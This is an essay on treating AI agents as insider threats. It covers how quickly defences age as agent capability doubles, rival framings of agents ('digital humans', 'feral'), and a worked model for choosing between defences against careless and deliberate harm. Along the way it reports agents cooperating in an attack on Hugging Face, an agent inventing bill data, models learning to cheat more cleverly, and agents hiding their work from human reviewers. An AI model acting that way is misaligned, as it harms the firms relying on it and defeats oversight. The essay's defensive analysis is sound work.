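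Defences also take time to replace. Suppose that a firm needs 12 months to install a new one, and that the length of task agents can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as recent reports suggest. By the time the new defence is ready, the old one will have to withstand agents that can complete tasks about ten times as long (2^(12/3.6)). If doubling takes 7.2 months, the tasks will be about three times as long. A firm does not have this problem with its staff, whose abilities change little from year to year.

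The evidence on whether progress is speeding up is mixed. METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models were rising about twice as fast as before. Anthropic staff with access to the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* People are poor judges of their own productivity, and 12 times the output per person would be hard to reconcile with a doubling of progress unless something else was slowing the work. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that the size of the effect is hard to determine. Anthropic also withheld the most important data. On a similar measure, OpenAI found only a small increase in its own rate of progress,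 according to Mother Jones.

The objection holds even without an acceleration, however, because steady doubling is enough to make a defence obsolete. More importantly, defences become obsolete at different rates. Denying an agent access to the payroll system also keeps out a cleverer agent, unless it finds a flaw or persuades somebody to let it in. A defence that relies on a person noticing something odd in the agent's work loses value much sooner, because it works only while the person is better at finding things than the agent is at hiding them. So human-like security may be adequate for a present agent in an ordinary office, but the firm has to test it again with each new model. The margin is smaller at the developers. The three models that METR connects with Anthropic's faster progress finished training between July and October and were still unreleased in November, so only Anthropic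 could have tested its defences against them.

### Agents as a category of their own

Mint's opinion column *Thinking of AI agents as digital humans is convenient* rejects the human comparison altogether. It argues that calling the agents in the Hugging Face attack ambitious or loyal hides what drives them, and that they were only making the most of their combined computing budget to reach the goal they had been given. The warning is fair, since people who were surprised that no agent's conscience stopped the attack were expecting a human conscience. But the column's own account doesn't explain why the agents helped each other. OpenAI had given them separate tasks, and their budgets were combined only because they chose to cooperate.

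In *Is AI becoming feral?*, the Oxford researchers Ravetz, Zumbrunn and Ramirez suggest a different word, "feral", for something once tame that has got out of control and become worse than wild. Their example is imported goats that escaped and stripped islands of their vegetation. The comparison is useful because goats do enormous damage without any hostility to the island, and a herd is dangerous even when no single goat is.

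Ravetz and colleagues also warn that trying to control a feral system can make it more dangerous. Similarly, Christiano reports that when developers penalise AI models for cheating during training, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. The comparison fails on reproduction, because feral goats multiply without help and the agents in July could not. It is also more useful for describing a danger than for deciding what to do about it. Barriers work against agents as well as goats, but firms can also keep agents out by following the advice they already follow for people.

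A separate category would be justified if it led to defences that the human insider threat model misses, such as planning for every copy of an agent to misbehave at once or repeating tests whenever the AI model changes. A firm could adopt both of these and still keep access limits and second approval. Until there is a fuller alternative, it seems more useful to start from the insider threat model and correct it where agents are known to differ from people.

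### Choosing between two defences

Even a firm that accepts the insider model has to decide whether to worry more about carelessness or disloyalty. Suppose it can afford one of two defences. Defence A stops 95% of careless harm but only 20% of deliberate harm. Defence B stops 70% of each. Let d be the share of cases that are deliberate, and k the harm from a deliberate case compared with a careless one. The harm that gets through, per case, is:

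past A = 0.05 × (1 − d) + 0.80 × k × d

past B = 0.30 × (1 − d) + 0.30 × k × d

A is better when the first is smaller, which works out as:

d / (1 − d) < 1 / (2k)

If deliberate and careless cases do equal harm (k = 1), A is better as long as fewer than a third of cases are deliberate. If a deliberate case does ten times the harm of a careless one (k = 10), A is better only if fewer than 1 in 21 cases, or about 5%, are deliberate. The table gives the results for 1,000 cases, counting a careless case as one unit of harm and a deliberate case as ten.

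| Deliberate cases in 1,000 | Cases past A | Cases past B | Harm past A | Harm past B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 65 | 300 | 209 | 354 |
| 100 | 125 | 300 | 845 | 570 |
| 400 | 350 | 300 | 3,230 | 1,380 |

In the middle row, a firm that counted incidents would choose A, which stops seven in eight of them, but it would suffer about 50% more harm than with B.

An agent counts as deliberate here if it looks for another way when something blocks it, whether or not it has intentions like a person's. The agent that invented the bill data would count as careless, because it did nothing to get past a check. The agents that attacked Hugging Face would count as deliberate.

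Nobody has measured d for agents. In the Trellix survey, about 40% of the incidents that security chiefs blamed on people were deliberate, which would favour B whichever way the firm counts. Agents' share could be far lower, since they make many ordinary mistakes. But the answer depends just as much on k. Someone who thinks one deliberate case could lead to a takeover will set k so high that almost any d favours B, while someone who expects leaked files and corrupted ledgers will set it much lower. These two people can therefore choose different defences even if they agree on everything agents have done so far.

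If the firm can afford both defences, it does much better than with either alone. If 100 of 1,000 cases are deliberate and the two defences fail independently, about 38 cases of all kinds get past both. If the defences tend to fail on the same cases, the number could rise to 75, still well below the 125 that get past A alone.
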